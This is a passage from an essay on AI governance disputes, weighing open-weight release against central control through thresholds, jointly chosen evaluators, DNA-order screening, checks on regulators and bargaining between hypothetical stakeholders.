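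Anthropic has used a rule of this kind. Its policy in May 2025 required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons such as pathogens. When it released Claude Opus 4 that month, the company said it had not established that the model had this ability but could no longer rule it out, so as a precaution it applied stricter safeguards than it had to earlier models. Anthropic had written the rule itself and also judged the result.

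The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold that is easier to check. Since August 2025, it has presumed that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the developer has extra duties even if the weights are open. Counting operations leaves much less room for dispute than testing beginners does. But the count measures neither misuse uplift nor the offense-defense balance, and a smaller model may be more dangerous than a larger one.

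Rules that tighten and loosen are also hard to reverse in practice, in either direction. Tightening a rule after a model's weights are released comes too late for that model. An agency that gains control of AI may find reasons to keep it when the measured danger falls. Testing models before release deals with the first problem. To deal with the second, the agency's powers could expire on a fixed date unless new measurements justify them.

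### Who should do the measuring

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to test it lightly, and a company that hopes to hold one of a few licences has a reason to find danger in its competitors' models. If each side expects the other's evaluator to favour the side that chose it, their reports will change few minds. The two sides could instead choose the evaluators together. Each might name one, and those two might choose a third, as happens in many commercial arbitrations.

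Some indirect evidence supports this. Kahan and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that culturally diverse communicators can reduce disagreement over science. In the economics experiment, people discounted an AI model when they thought it favoured their opponents, but barely at all when they read that it might be biased in some unspecified way. An evaluator might therefore lose little trust by admitting that its methods are imperfect, but much more if one side can link it to the other side.

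Choosing evaluators together wouldn't stop people from rejecting them later. In the 2011 study of the fictional scientist, people judged whether he was an expert largely by his conclusion. A supporter of open weights who helped choose an evaluator could think her less qualified once she reports that AI doubles a beginner's chance of success. It would help if both sides publicly accepted her methods beforehand, as in an adversarial collaboration, so that anyone who changed their mind would have to explain why.

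There is no clear example yet of opponents in the dispute over central control choosing an evaluator together. The closest may be from summer 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Rivals have an incentive to look for faults, so their tests should be less forgiving than a developer's own. But both companies sold access to closed models, so a supporter of wide access might reasonably suspect them of sharing an interest. A stronger version would pair a developer of open-weight models with a group that works on preventing pandemics.

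### Remedies that leave power spread out

Some ways of limiting misuse give very little power to anyone. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can check orders for parts of dangerous viruses, and they can do this whether or not AI models are open.

Suppose such checks would prevent half of all serious misuse and add only 0.1 percentage points to the chance that somebody abuses power. Using the same rule as before:

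| | Harm prevented | Harm added | Favours the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% × ½ × 1 = 0.05 | 0.1% × 1 = 0.001 | Yes |
| Ben | 2% × ½ × 1 = 0.01 | 0.1% × 1 = 0.001 | Yes |
| Carla | 10% × ½ × 1 = 0.05 | 0.1% × 3 = 0.003 | Yes |

All three would support the checks even though they disagree about the danger and about how bad an abuse of power would be. The checks could also weaken the case for central control. If the checks prevented more than 60% of misuse, Ana's estimate of the remaining danger would fall below 4%, and she would no longer favour central control.

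The real figures are unknown, and checks on DNA would not prevent attacks on a hospital's computers. The idea still appeals to people who disagree about much else. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, encouraged open-weight models and proposed that institutions receiving federal research money should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. Zuckerberg has similarly proposed pairing wide distribution of AI with tighter rules on harmful materials.

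A person who finds this combination convenient should still ask whether the checks work. Advocates of open weights have a motive to overstate how much the checks can do, because effective checks make openness look safer, while advocates of licences have a motive to understate it. One could test the checks by placing disguised orders for harmless fragments of a dangerous sequence and counting how many suppliers notice.

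Where control seems necessary, limits on the controller can make it more acceptable. In the original example, central control added 2 percentage points to the chance of abuse. If courts, outside auditors and protected whistleblowers reduced this to half a point, the added harm would fall to 0.005 for Ben and 0.015 for Carla. Each figure is less than the harm that person thinks control would prevent, so both would favour it without changing their minds about misuse.

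In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. Because these measures are checks on companies, they would not reassure someone whose main fear is that a government will use AI against its own citizens. Independent courts and limits on surveillance would matter more to that person.

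Such limits work only if people believe in them. Someone who thinks regulators always end up serving the companies they regulate will expect the same of an auditor.

### Bargaining openly over values

People who care about different things can sometimes trade concessions without agreeing on which danger is greater. If Ana mainly fears biological weapons and Carla mainly fears political surveillance, Ana could accept open release of most models in return for strict testing of those that are good at biology. Carla could accept that testing in return for a ban on using its results to monitor political groups.

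SB 53 is somewhat like this. It placed duties on the largest developers and set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, which would give researchers access to computing power they could not afford. It left out a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, the most contested part of an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Supporters of open weights had argued that nobody could shut down a model once other people had copies. But the lawmakers were bargaining over duties, and they seldom said openly how they weighed terrorism against concentrated power.

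If Carla admits that she opposes central control because she fears tyranny, Ana can stop sending her studies about viruses and start proposing limits on the controller. Carla would also feel less pressure to argue that misuse is rare. But bargaining creates new reasons to exaggerate. If officials tend to compromise between the two positions, Ana gains by claiming that the chance of misuse is 20%, and Carla gains by claiming that nothing could outweigh her fear of tyranny.

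Calling the dispute a matter of values can also become an excuse for ignoring evidence. A minister who has decided that people will never agree may cancel the next laboratory trial, even though Ben would change sides if the trial convinced him that misuse was likely. It is worth asking whose mind a finding could change before concluding that it would change nobody's. Even people who would keep their position need the finding, because it affects how much testing, screening or defence is worth paying for.

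Compromise is a poor answer when one side is right about the facts. Suppose a government compromises on open models by letting half of the developers release their weights. If open models would help terrorists a great deal, the public would still face nearly all of the danger, because an attacker needs only one capable model, and would have fewer companies to choose from. If open models add little danger, the compromise reduces competition and provides almost no protection.

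A compromise over how long a restriction lasts or what subjects it covers can work better than one over the number of developers. For example, the government could restrict only models that pass a biology test set by both sides. The restriction would expire after two years unless a large new trial found that such models help beginners. Ben would get open release after a delay if he is right, and if Ana is right, the restriction would continue because of a trial Ben had already agreed to.
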